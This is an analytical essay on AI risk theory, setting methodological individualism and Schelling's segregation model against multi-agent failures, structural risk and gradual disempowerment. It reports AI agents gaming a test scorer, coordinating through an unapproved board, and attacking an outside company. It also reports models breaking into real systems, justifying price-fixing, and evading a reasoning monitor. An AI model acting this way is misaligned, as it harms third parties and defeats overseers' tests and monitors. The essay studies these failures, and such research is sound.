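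Game theorists can explain some rules as equilibria. Once everybody drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. This explains why the rule lasts, but a rule to drive on the left would last just as well, so we have to look at a country's history to learn why it has one rather than the other. A theorist could also treat the writing of a law as an earlier game between parties and lobbyists, but that game would have its own rules, which would also need explaining.

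Preferences raise a similar difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having a fixed set of them. A sadist with consistent preferences satisfies the utility axioms, but adding his utility to everyone else's does not make those preferences acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each following standards that the people concerned have negotiated for its role. A game-theoretic model can include such standards, but only after someone has worked out what they are.

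An AI system may also change what people want. Suppose one user of Mark's social network likes calm news in January but prefers angry news by June, after months of his recommendations. A single fixed utility function can't represent this change. We could represent it with two, but we would still have to choose which one to use when judging whether the system has harmed her.

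## Is the single-agent picture a form of methodological individualism?

Rational-choice tools start from individuals who have goals, and some critics of AI research trace its problems to that starting point. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) argue that the dominant approach to analyzing and building AI systems rests on methodological individualism, the doctrine that we should explain social events by the actions and reasons of individuals. If they are right, the single-agent picture would be another example of an approach that social scientists have debated for a century. Both start from the individual, but most methodological individualists explain events through the actions of many individuals rather than one.

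### From Weber to Elster

The sociologist Max Weber gave methodological individualism its main statement in *Economy and Society* (1922). He had no objection to people saying that a company has plans or that a state has suffered a loss. In sociology, though, he wanted to treat companies and states as the results of what individual people do, because only individuals act for reasons that we can understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* illustrates this with someone who coughs and then apologizes. The cough is mere behavior, but the apology is an action, and we understand it once we know what the person meant by it. To understand a company's apology, Weber would look for the people who decided to issue it.

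Émile Durkheim, another founder of sociology, took the opposite view, holism. He held that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts and not in the minds of individuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*.

Joseph Schumpeter coined the term "methodological individualism" in 1908. As Hodgson (2007) explains in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, he used it only for the method of pure economic theory, in which economists start from what people want and work out what they will buy and sell. He left it to other sciences to explain why people want what they do.

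In the 1950s, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins turned the method into a general rule. He distinguished "half-way" explanations, which explain one large-scale fact by another, from "rock-bottom" explanations, which start from the beliefs, resources and relationships of individuals. For example, full employment is a half-way explanation of inflation. A rock-bottom explanation might be that employers who can't find staff offer higher wages, and then raise their prices to pay for them.

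The social theorist Jon Elster used the doctrine in the 1980s to criticize a common kind of Marxist explanation. He complained that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". For example, some Marxists said that capitalists keep a pool of workers unemployed because this holds down wages. Elster objected that no individual capitalist has a reason to do so, even if low wages serve the interests of capitalists as a group. Suppose an industry has a hundred firms, and one of them could earn an extra $10,000 by hiring another worker. The hire would raise wages across the industry by $50,000 in total, but the firm's own share is only $500, so it hires.

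These writers differ over how much the doctrine requires. In its strong form, only facts about individuals can explain social phenomena. In its weak form, an explanation has to show how individuals bring about the result, but it can also include relations between them, such as who employs whom. Watkins included relationships, so he held the weak form. Elster is harder to place, because he allowed only individuals and "their properties, goals, and beliefs", and it is unclear whether being someone's employer is a property. Hodgson argues that nobody has ever explained a social phenomenon using only facts about individuals. He admits that a single counterexample would refute him, but he has not found one.

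### Schelling's stars and zeros

A simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling shows that methodological individualists need not believe a society is whatever its members want it to be.

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, arranged 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line in random order. Each symbol represents a person, whose neighbors are the four nearest people on each side. People are content if at least half of these eight are of their own kind. Discontented people take turns moving to the nearest place that meets this demand.

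At the start, 26 of the 70 people are discontented. After they take their turns, another eight have become discontented because the people around them have changed. Once those eight take their turns, everybody is content. The line now consists of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 people each, alternating between zeros and stars. 81.5% of neighbors are of the same kind, and 30 people have no neighbor of the other kind.

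No agent in the model sought this outcome. Every agent would have been content with a half-and-half neighborhood, which they would all have had if stars and zeros had alternated along the line. Schelling got similar results on a board of 208 squares, and suggested that readers try it with pennies and nickels. *Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg, 2012) found that even agents who prefer to be in the minority tend to end up segregated, as long as they care about the make-up of their wider community.

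Schelling's explanation is individualist in the weak sense. It shows step by step how individuals produce the pattern, but it also depends on who lives next to whom. It also shows why it is risky to infer motives from results, since someone who saw only the final line might conclude that stars strongly dislike zeros.

Schelling's model does not explain why American cities are segregated. A historian would still have to study landlords, lenders and laws to explain that. Schelling deliberately left out organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and he conceded that civil rights and fairness might make both more pressing than his own subject. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a short online note, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as Americans practiced it.

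Still, individualists can clearly describe institutional dynamics. The bank run and the race between AI teams work like Schelling's line, because in each case people with understandable aims together produce a result none of them wanted.

### The teller and the bank

In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, Lukes (1968) accepted that society consists of people but denied that facts about people are therefore enough to explain it. Whether they are enough depends on what counts as a fact about a person, and he distinguished four kinds of such facts.

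| Facts about a person | What they presuppose |
|---|---|
| Genes, brain states | Nothing mental or social |
| Aggression, gratification | A mind, but nothing social |
| Cooperation, power, esteem | Some kind of social setting |
| Cashing a check, saluting, voting | A particular institution, such as a bank |

In an example Lukes borrowed, a visiting Martian sees a man mark a piece of paper that someone has handed him through iron bars. We explain the scene by telling the Martian that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip. Individualists who refuse to mention institutions can't give this explanation or most other everyday ones. Those who do mention tellers and withdrawals can explain the scene, but there are no tellers without banks, so their explanation still depends on the bank they have swept "under the carpet".

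The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Methodological Individualism and Social Knowledge* (1994) that economic theories need social elements even under the strictest standard assumptions. In a passage that Hodgson quotes, he wrote that "individual behavior is always mediated by social relations". Prices are one such social element. In the textbook model of a competitive market, buyers and sellers decide how much to trade at the going price, but none of them sets it.

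Hodgson adds that trade presupposes a shared language, property rights and some way of enforcing contracts. Explaining these by the actions of earlier individuals only leads back to earlier rules, as it does in game theory.

Defenders of individualism think Lukes misread it. Bulle and Di Iorio, in *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, find it hard to justify reading the doctrine as a ban on referring to institutions. They seem right about Weber, who readily talked about states and companies as long as he could trace what they did to people. Lukes's objection therefore doesn't defeat the weak form. In a discussion with them, Lukes even sympathizes with the demand that "history must have microfoundations", provided that the account of individuals includes their circumstances. Hodgson also accepts the weak form, but he sees no reason to name it after individuals when relations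 between them explain as much.

The philosophers Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argue that it is better to leave individuals out of an explanation when a large-scale pattern would persist through many changes in what particular people do. One of their examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another. There are many ways to run a democracy, so a record of what each minister and voter was thinking would obscure what the peaceful countries have in common.

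### A society of one

Methodological individualists explain a society through the actions of its many members, but the single-agent picture has no society to explain, because only one agent in it has reasons for what it does and everyone else is part of the environment.

In Schelling's line, the first star to move passes six neighbors and settles where half of its new neighbors are stars. We could predict this move exactly while treating the other 69 people as fixed objects. But to predict that eight people who began content would become discontented, or that the line would end up in six blocks, we have to give all 70 people preferences and let them respond to one another.

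Methodological individualism requires us to ask about the institutional dynamics behind the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom's programmers make a disastrous mistake, and Weber would ask what they thought they were doing. Perhaps they skipped a test because a rival was about to release its own machine, or perhaps one of them noticed the problem and had no reason to report it. Elster would ask why their employer's interest in survival did not give any particular manager a reason to slow down.

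Bostrom could fairly reply that he was describing a machine, not explaining a society, and that people's reasons would hardly affect a powerful enough machine. But this reply assumes the machine is that powerful, and that assumption doesn't come from methodological individualism.

The single-agent picture has more in common with atomism, an older doctrine, than with methodological individualism. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed that we consider people as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. An atomist first describes such people completely and then works out what happens when they meet. The machine in the paperclip story also starts with a complete goal and no ties to anyone, but it never meets an equal. Weber's individualism does not require people to be without ties, because the reasons they act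 on can come from their families, churches and jobs.

The single-agent picture resembles the individualism of economists in one way, since both take goals as given. Schumpeter's pure theory did not explain why people want bread, and the usual argument about a misaligned machine starts with its utility function already in place. How the machine got that function is a separate question, and the answer involves its makers' employers, customers and competitors.

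### Can a group be the one agent?

The single agent could be a firm, or thousands of copies of an AI model, rather than one machine, if such groups can count as agents. Weber thought only individual people could be agents. List and fellow philosopher Philip Pettit disagree, and a puzzle about courts helps explain why.

Three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. By law, he owes damages only if the two had a valid contract and he broke it. The judges vote as follows.

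| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of judges can hold that a contract was valid, that the builder broke it and that he owes nothing, even though each judge is consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. A rule cannot guarantee that a court will answer all of its questions consistently if it gives every judge equal weight and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

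A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. It then orders the builder to pay, although two of its three judges think he owes nothing. The judgment still comes entirely from the judges' votes, but we can't learn the court's position on damages by asking the judges for theirs. List and Pettit hold that a group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way, and acts on them, can be an agent in its own right.

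The same problem could arise in an AI company whose directors agree that they should release a model if and only if its tests are complete and its safeguards work. If they vote like the judges, a majority believes that the tests are complete, a majority believes that the safeguards work, and a majority opposes the release. A company that leaves such contradictions unresolved is hard to treat as one agent. A company with procedures for resolving them is easier to treat as one, but outsiders who did so would still miss some things. For example, an engineer who lost the argument can resign or talk to a regulator, while the outweighed preferences in a single agent's utility function can't lead to separate actions of this kind.

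Copies of a model are not necessarily consistent with one another, even though their shared character makes a fleet of them look like an easier case. Three copies that have each read a different part of the builder's file could return exactly the three sets of votes in the table. Copies can also work against one another. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate the price of a house, one copy tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it, and it would be strange to call the pair a single agent.

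Copies that share a bad habit can all fail in the same way without coordinating. To count as one agent, a fleet would need a common goal, some way of pooling what its members know, and a procedure for settling conflicts between them. Shulman's superorganisms, whose members would die for a shared aim, come close to meeting these conditions. Most commercial fleets probably meet them only within a particular project. Even a fleet that fully met them would still face owners, rivals and governments, so calling it one agent would describe only its internal organization.

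### Individualism or missing interaction?

Sarkar and Faik's complaint is partly about where values come from. In their account, technical work on alignment aims to build systems that reproduce the values of a collection of individuals, and so takes those values as its starting point. They argue that institutions, organizations and communities shape what people value, and that studying individuals can at best show which values a model reproduces, not how people came to hold them.

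They propose using a theory called institutional logics to study the decisions behind an AI system. According to this theory, institutions such as the family, the state, the market and the profession each have their own standards of what is reasonable and who has authority. One of their examples is an imaginary university that buys an AI tutor from an outside company. Officially, the tutor assists human tutors, but internal documents mention savings on graduate students' labor. The students also object that the company trained the system on records of their past tutoring. An analyst would ask which institution's standards guided each decision. Professors on the oversight committee may protect the quality of teaching, but nobody with power speaks for the students' jobs or their rights over the data.

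No test of the AI tutor on its own would reveal this conflict, so the example supports their case for looking at organizations. But the example is invented, and they acknowledge that the method still needs a real case study.

Sarkar and Faik's charge of individualism does not fit the single-agent picture very well, because much of the work they criticize already includes several agents. They object, for example, that Stańczak and colleagues reduce aligning AI with institutions to a principal-agent relationship, and that Leibo and colleagues reduce social norms to penalties imposed by individuals. Both approaches may be too narrow, but a principal and an agent respond to each other, and a penalty requires at least two parties. Sarkar and Faik also want future work to connect institutional logics with how individual people reason, which is roughly what a weak individualist would ask for.

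Another group of critics embraces individualism. In *Agentic Microphysics*, a manifesto for AI safety research, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have mostly studied models in isolation, which is no longer enough once AI systems have memories, use tools and interact over long periods. Agents that are harmless when tested alone may together spread a false rumor or fix prices. Their method is a "mechanism-based form of *methodological individualism*", and Schelling's model is one of their examples.

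Pierucci and colleagues use "agentic microphysics" to mean the study of local interactions in which one agent's output becomes another's input. To explain a collective danger, researchers would write rules for these interactions, such as who sees whose messages, who acts first and what each agent remembers, and simulate them to see whether the danger appears. They would then vary the rules to find out what causes the danger and what prevents it, and compare the results with real systems. This is the weak form of methodological individualism, because Pierucci and colleagues count such rules, along with incentives and institutions, among the causes and deny that everything reduces to individuals.

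Pierucci and colleagues had AI agents browse a simulated news feed of 48 items and choose which to endorse. The agents picked almost exclusively from the first few positions. Visible likes influenced their choices among those items, but even many likes did not get an item near the bottom endorsed. The researchers conclude that an attacker who controlled the ranking could steer a whole population of agents.

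The experiment supports the manifesto less than they suggest, because a test of one agent with one feed could have revealed the preference for top positions. The feed's order was also random each time, so this preference alone would not make the agents converge on the same items. A population matters more when many agents share a ranking and their endorsements affect it, as they do on many real websites. An item that a few agents happen to endorse early may then rise to the top and attract all the other agents.

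Whatever the experiment's limits, Pierucci and colleagues show that someone can be a methodological individualist and reject the single-agent picture. A writer can also adopt that picture without being an individualist, for example by saying that "capital" is building AI to replace workers. This explains events by a single agent without mentioning any individuals, and Elster would have objected to it for that reason. The right criticism of the single-agent picture is that it leaves out interaction. Giving up individualism would not fix this, because a theory about one state or corporation can leave out interaction as completely as a theory about one machine.

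## What does a single-agent model miss when many AIs and institutions interact?

A model could safely leave out interaction if giving each AI system the right goal removed every serious danger. One way to check is to imagine correcting a single participant and ask whether the harm would still happen. In the paperclip story it would not, because a machine with a better goal would leave everyone alive.

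In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used this test to identify what they called structural risk. Most policy writing at the time divided AI risks into misuse, where a person does harm with the technology, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories concern the last step before the harm. Structural risk begins earlier, when a technology changes what people have reason to do, and it changes little if any one of them behaves better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

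One historical example is the railways before the First World War. Armies travelled by train on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited might face an enemy that had already mobilized, which gave even a purely defensive government a reason to mobilize at the first alarm. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways contributed to the war.

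The AI version concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends partly on a country's ability to strike back. If AI helps a rival find the country's hidden submarines and missiles, the country may fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve any AI.

Competitive pressure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. At the time, Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole self-driving unit.

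By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the crash had both structural and individual causes. An engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim's life. But a replacement for any one engineer would have faced the same pressure, so structure explains how often such crashes happen better than it explains any particular crash.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described how humanity might die out without any one person or machine being the main cause. The longest of his stories goes roughly like this:

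1. Competing software firms sell AI that does the work of managers.
2. Companies that use it negotiate and act faster, and the others fall behind.
3. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they no longer need human workers or outside suppliers.
4. They sell excellent goods very cheaply, so it is hard to show in court that they harm anyone, and regulators can't follow what they are doing.
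5. Countries with strict rules lose business to lenient ones, and relax their rules.
6. People eventually realize that the companies are not serving them, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
7. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In the original, companies abandon banks for digital currencies, but in another version the banks automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep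 going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

In a shorter story, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if their monitoring systems detect an attack, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the response does not help if their orders are to retaliate.

Critch accepts that agents do all of this, but he thinks we can describe the same events in terms of either the agents or the process, much as we can describe a body in terms of chemistry or biology. He thinks the agent description suggests one remedy, giving every system a strong aversion to pushing people aside, and the process description suggests another, reducing the competitive pressure.

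The second step of the story is open to doubt. A reviewer of Critch's post objected that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation. If inefficient companies survive for decades, people have much longer to notice the trend.

### Would aligned systems coordinate for their users?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on reflective oracles and FairBot, challenged the production web scenario in the comments. He asked how shareholders could lose everything if each company's AI really worked for them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive could produce as efficiently as any rival and then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If it foresaw a catastrophe, it would tell the board and seek human help to prevent it. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as other systems worked to build factories.

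Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a company very little. Suppose one investor saves 95% of its income while the average investor saves 99%, and wealth grows in proportion to saving. By the time the economy is 10,000 times as large, the first investor still has about two-thirds of its original share. (Christiano's own rough figure was half.)

Carl Shulman argued that a few governments have power over most of the relevant companies. These governments have regulated firms and invaded countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers merely told them the truth about the danger, they would have strong reason to stop it, and they are few enough to bargain with one another.

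Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and argued that competition would gradually reduce it. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to make more decisions by itself. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may make harder to reach.

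Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy from day to day, while drifting away from what they want, is a central example of misalignment. Part of this dispute is about what "misalignment" means. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if we infer misalignment from bad results, it becomes an explanation for every failure and we can no longer test it. Christiano mostly avoids this problem because he judges a system by what it understood when it acted. By that standard, though, a chief executive that gave an honest warning and then followed orders is a borderline case.

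The rest of the dispute is about how much oversight slows growth. Suppose a reckless company grows by 20% a year and a rival starts at the same size. If careful supervision reduces the rival's growth to 19%, the rival will still be 85% as large after twenty years and can probably protect itself. If supervision reduces its growth to 10%, it will be only 18% as large. Christiano expected something like the first case. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny but expected a significant disadvantage early on, and neither had measurements.

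Shulman's argument also has a gap, because leaders can learn from honest advice that a race will end badly, but the advice doesn't make a rival's promise binding. Governments have sometimes solved this problem, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not always.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem," Critch wrote, and Christiano replied that they were on broadly the same page, though they still disagreed about which research would help most. Critch guessed that the chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom was 10% or more, and that the chance of a takeover by a single power was about 3% at most.

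### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to take it. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

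AI weakens this need as it takes over the work. A government funded by taxes on workers has a strong reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If its revenue comes from automated companies instead, it has less reason to do so, and a general strike would put little pressure on it. Citizens can still vote, but the companies have more money for lobbying, and AI systems produce more of what voters read and watch. Ordinarily, people can use politics to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct politics, but if they lose influence over all three at once, they can no longer use one to regain influence over another.

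Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of how this might go. Many have governments that pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive the change if they are in place beforehand. Christiano's reply also applies here because aligned assistants could warn people about what was happening, but they would have to do so while people still had enough bargaining power to act. The argument is a forecast based on incentives, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

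### Fifty agents and two opinions

Experiments can test the narrower claim that a group may reach an outcome that its members would not reach alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same language model and choosing between two opinions. At each step, the simulation told one randomly chosen agent what all the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The study repeated this with nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions.

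In one test, groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that began evenly divided consistently moved toward "gender self-identification". When 45 agents began with "biological sex classification", virtually every group stayed with it, but when 35 did, the result varied from run to run. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always returned to renewable energy.

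One formula describes nearly all the results:

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

*P* is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion, and *m* is the share of the group that holds that opinion minus the share that holds the other. The agent's own leaning is *h*, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2. An agent with a leaning of 0.1 picks the first opinion 60% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 6% of the time when 45 of the 50 are against it. That is less than the 10% who hold the opinion at the start, so support shrinks until the group settles with about two supporters. With a leaning of 0.5, an agent picks it 23% of the time against the same majority, which is more than 10%, so support grows until the group has changed its mind. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups can get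 stuck on the opinion they would not otherwise choose for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

The paper's title suggests a stronger result than this. "Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose if it started evenly split, and neither opinion has to be harmful. The agents learn how many others disagree with them, but not why. De Marzo and colleagues also warn that a small number of hostile agents could permanently change a group's opinion. In their main example, the change lasted after the hostile agents had gone, but it took 35 of them to turn 50 ordinary agents.

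As with Pierucci and colleagues' news feed, a test of one agent could have revealed the problem if it had told the agent that it faced 45 opponents. The formula, which describes how a single agent answers, predicted quite accurately which groups would get stuck.

### High prices without an agreement

Economists had earlier found a group effect that would harm buyers in a real market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each program was designed to maximize only its own profit, had access to recent prices and could not communicate with the others. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, which made the move unprofitable,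 and then both gradually raised their prices again.

Each program did what its owner would have wanted, and customers paid higher prices as a result. The programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn this, in a market that hardly changed, so it was unclear whether this would happen outside a simulation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) later examined German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where a station had only one or two competitors, profit margins rose only if the station and its competitors had all adopted the software.

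Language models can collude too. *Institutional AI* cites market simulations in which they divided up the products among themselves without being told to. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found justifications for price-fixing in a business test after describing the practice as unethical. The simple programs had no concept of price-fixing, so nobody could have trained them to disapprove of it. A language model that knows the practice is wrong and joins in anyway has an individual fault that better training might correct. In this respect, the single-agent remedy is more useful for more capable systems.

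### Kinds of failure, and an intelligence made of parts

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, provide a taxonomy of such failures. As Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, summarize it, there are three main kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents with compatible goals fail to act together, like two polite drivers who keep stopping for each other.
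- Conflict: agents with different goals harm one another, as in Critch's war between automated arsenals.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when others need them to compete, as the pricing programs did.

The taxonomy is useful because the remedies differ. Better communication may help the drivers, but it would help the pricing programs keep prices high. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, since people could lose their influence while AI systems cooperated smoothly and broke no rules.

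A group of agents might also be more capable than any of its members. The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of more limited agents with different skills. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze them. None could produce the report alone. A larger network of this kind might eventually do everything that people can do, perhaps while hiring people for occasional specialized tasks.

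The argument is mostly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. Such a network could cross the threshold without anyone noticing, because no laboratory would have a finished system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

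Part of their case is out of date. They pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but the strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models become more capable, there is less need to combine them with others. Specialized models are still cheaper, though, and companies already run their best models in large teams.

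### Two sets of incidents in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what Greenblatt and two METR researchers learned from the agents' records. One agent started the board after deciding that it could not solve its task honestly, and more than fifty others posted within a few hours. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the group. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

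Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it to them. In every run, one copy of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for continuing the task when this could do harm. It found no coordination between agents, no goal beyond the task and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

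| What explains it | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| The character of one agent | Wanting to pass the test enough to cheat | Explaining away evidence and taking reckless risks |
| Interaction between agents | One agent's idea reaching hundreds within days | Nothing |
| The organizations involved | Tests that let separate agents communicate | A faulty setup and safety tests that missed the problem |

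The single-agent model explains most of what happened at Anthropic and a good deal of what happened at OpenAI, where one internal model accounted for nearly all the activity and its copies shared the same character. But shared character alone does not explain why one copy started the board, hundreds followed and at least one refused to take part. The number of agents also matters. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting such a board, the chance that at least one would start it is about 70%, yet testing a few dozen agents individually would probably not reveal the behavior.

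The agents may also have influenced one another's judgment. Großmann quotes one that recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This resembles the conformity experiment, but the agent's stated reason may not be why it continued. Anthropic at first believed its models' statements that they were in a simulation, but later withdrew that conclusion. When its researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A similar rerun of the OpenAI incident, without any mention of peers, would show how much the peers influenced the agent.

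We know much less about OpenAI's part in the events because its agreement with the investigators covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the company's safeguards and its plans to fix them. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, which raises the question of why nobody stopped them.

### Good institutions and bad agents

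A defender of the single-agent picture could accept all of this and still insist on getting individual agents right first, because institutions are made up of agents. A court is little use if every judge takes bribes, and human institutions work as well as they do because many people in them are fairly honest. If AI systems do most of the inspecting and judging, a flaw they all share will affect the whole system.

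Bisconti and colleagues, who favor governing AI through institutions, acknowledge that an AI supervisor may have the same biases as the agents it watches, and that several supervisors may fail together. Suppose each of three supervisors catches 90% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one action in a thousand, but if they have identical blind spots, they miss one in ten. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed its worst incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

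Skill at cooperation can also make bad agents more harmful. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and made sacrifices for the group, all of which good organizations try to encourage. If they had cooperated less, the attack would probably have been smaller. Yudkowsky warned in his debate with Hanson that machines good at cooperating with one another might also agree to leave people out.

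Correcting individual agents also has measurable effects. In simulated repeats of the Anthropic incidents, the model behind the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the tendency to explain away evidence. Nobody has comparable figures for the effect of a treaty or a liability law. Tomašev and colleagues would put networks of agents in supervised markets cut off from the open internet, but they still include the safety of each agent as one of four layers of protection.

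This is a strong case for making single agents safe, and it shows that institutions alone are not enough. In his exchange with Critch, Shulman went further and said that fairly reliable alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk. That may be true of the production web, where the companies' systems eventually stop serving their owners, but not of the pricing programs, which served their owners well at everyone else's expense, or of a government that no longer needs its citizens.

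Alignment also takes time that competing companies are reluctant to give it. Anthropic's incidents fit the single-agent picture better than any other case here. The company cites the difficulty of testing for such behavior as one reason to support a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

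## What do explanations from ideas and from social position each predict?

Economists can describe price-fixing, arms races and bank runs with mathematics that most writers on AI danger already knew, yet few of those writers applied it to such situations. An internalist would explain this by the field's ideas and methods, and an externalist by social conditions, such as who the writers were and who paid them. Historians of science argued about these two kinds of explanation for much of the twentieth century, mostly with physics in mind. Explaining the early agenda of AI safety raises the same difficulties.

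### Newton's cannons

The argument gained prominence in 1931, when the Soviet physicist Boris Hessen presented *The Social and Economic Roots of Newton's Principia* to a congress of historians in London. Newton's *Principia* (1687) set out his laws of motion and gravitation. According to *Boris Hessen at the Crossroads of Science*, Hessen held that a rising class of merchants and manufacturers needed better transport, mines and weapons, and that their technical problems determined what physicists studied. Gunners, for instance, wanted to know how air slows a cannonball, and Newton spent much of the *Principia*'s second book on bodies moving through air and water.

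Hessen also tried to explain why Newton never arrived at the law of conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form but is never created or destroyed. Hessen argued that industry did not yet run on steam engines, so nobody had a practical motive to study how heat turns into motion. In the case of AI, the puzzle is also why able people left something out.

The American sociologist Robert Merton published a milder account in 1938. Many historians remember him as a thoroughgoing externalist, but Shapin (1988), in *Understanding the Merton Thesis*, doubts that some of them had read him. Merton asked why science became popular and respected in seventeenth-century England, and why scientists turned to some subjects more than others. He attributed much of science's popularity to Puritan values, though he admitted that science had also flourished in Catholic Italy. He thought military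 and economic needs helped explain the choice of subjects, but that scientists might have chosen much the same ones without them. He wrote that specific discoveries "belong to the internal history of science".

Merton's restriction is useful for AI. Bostrom's argument that a paperclip maximizer would protect its goal is like a discovery, in that we can check the reasoning without knowing anything about Bostrom. Spending years on one such machine, and hardly any time on a cartel of them, is a choice of subject. Social causes are much more likely to explain that choice than to explain the argument.

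Schuster (2020), in *Beyond Internalism and Externalism*, describes an internalist as someone who takes the history of science to be the history of its "inner intellectual logic". The historian Alexandre Koyré wrote the most admired internalist history of the Scientific Revolution. He saw it as a change in thought, in which scholars gave up a finite cosmos with a natural place for everything and began to treat space as infinite and geometrical. In a 1943 essay, he denied that Galileo had learned his science from the shipyards and arsenals of Venice, and said that Galileo had taught the workers there.

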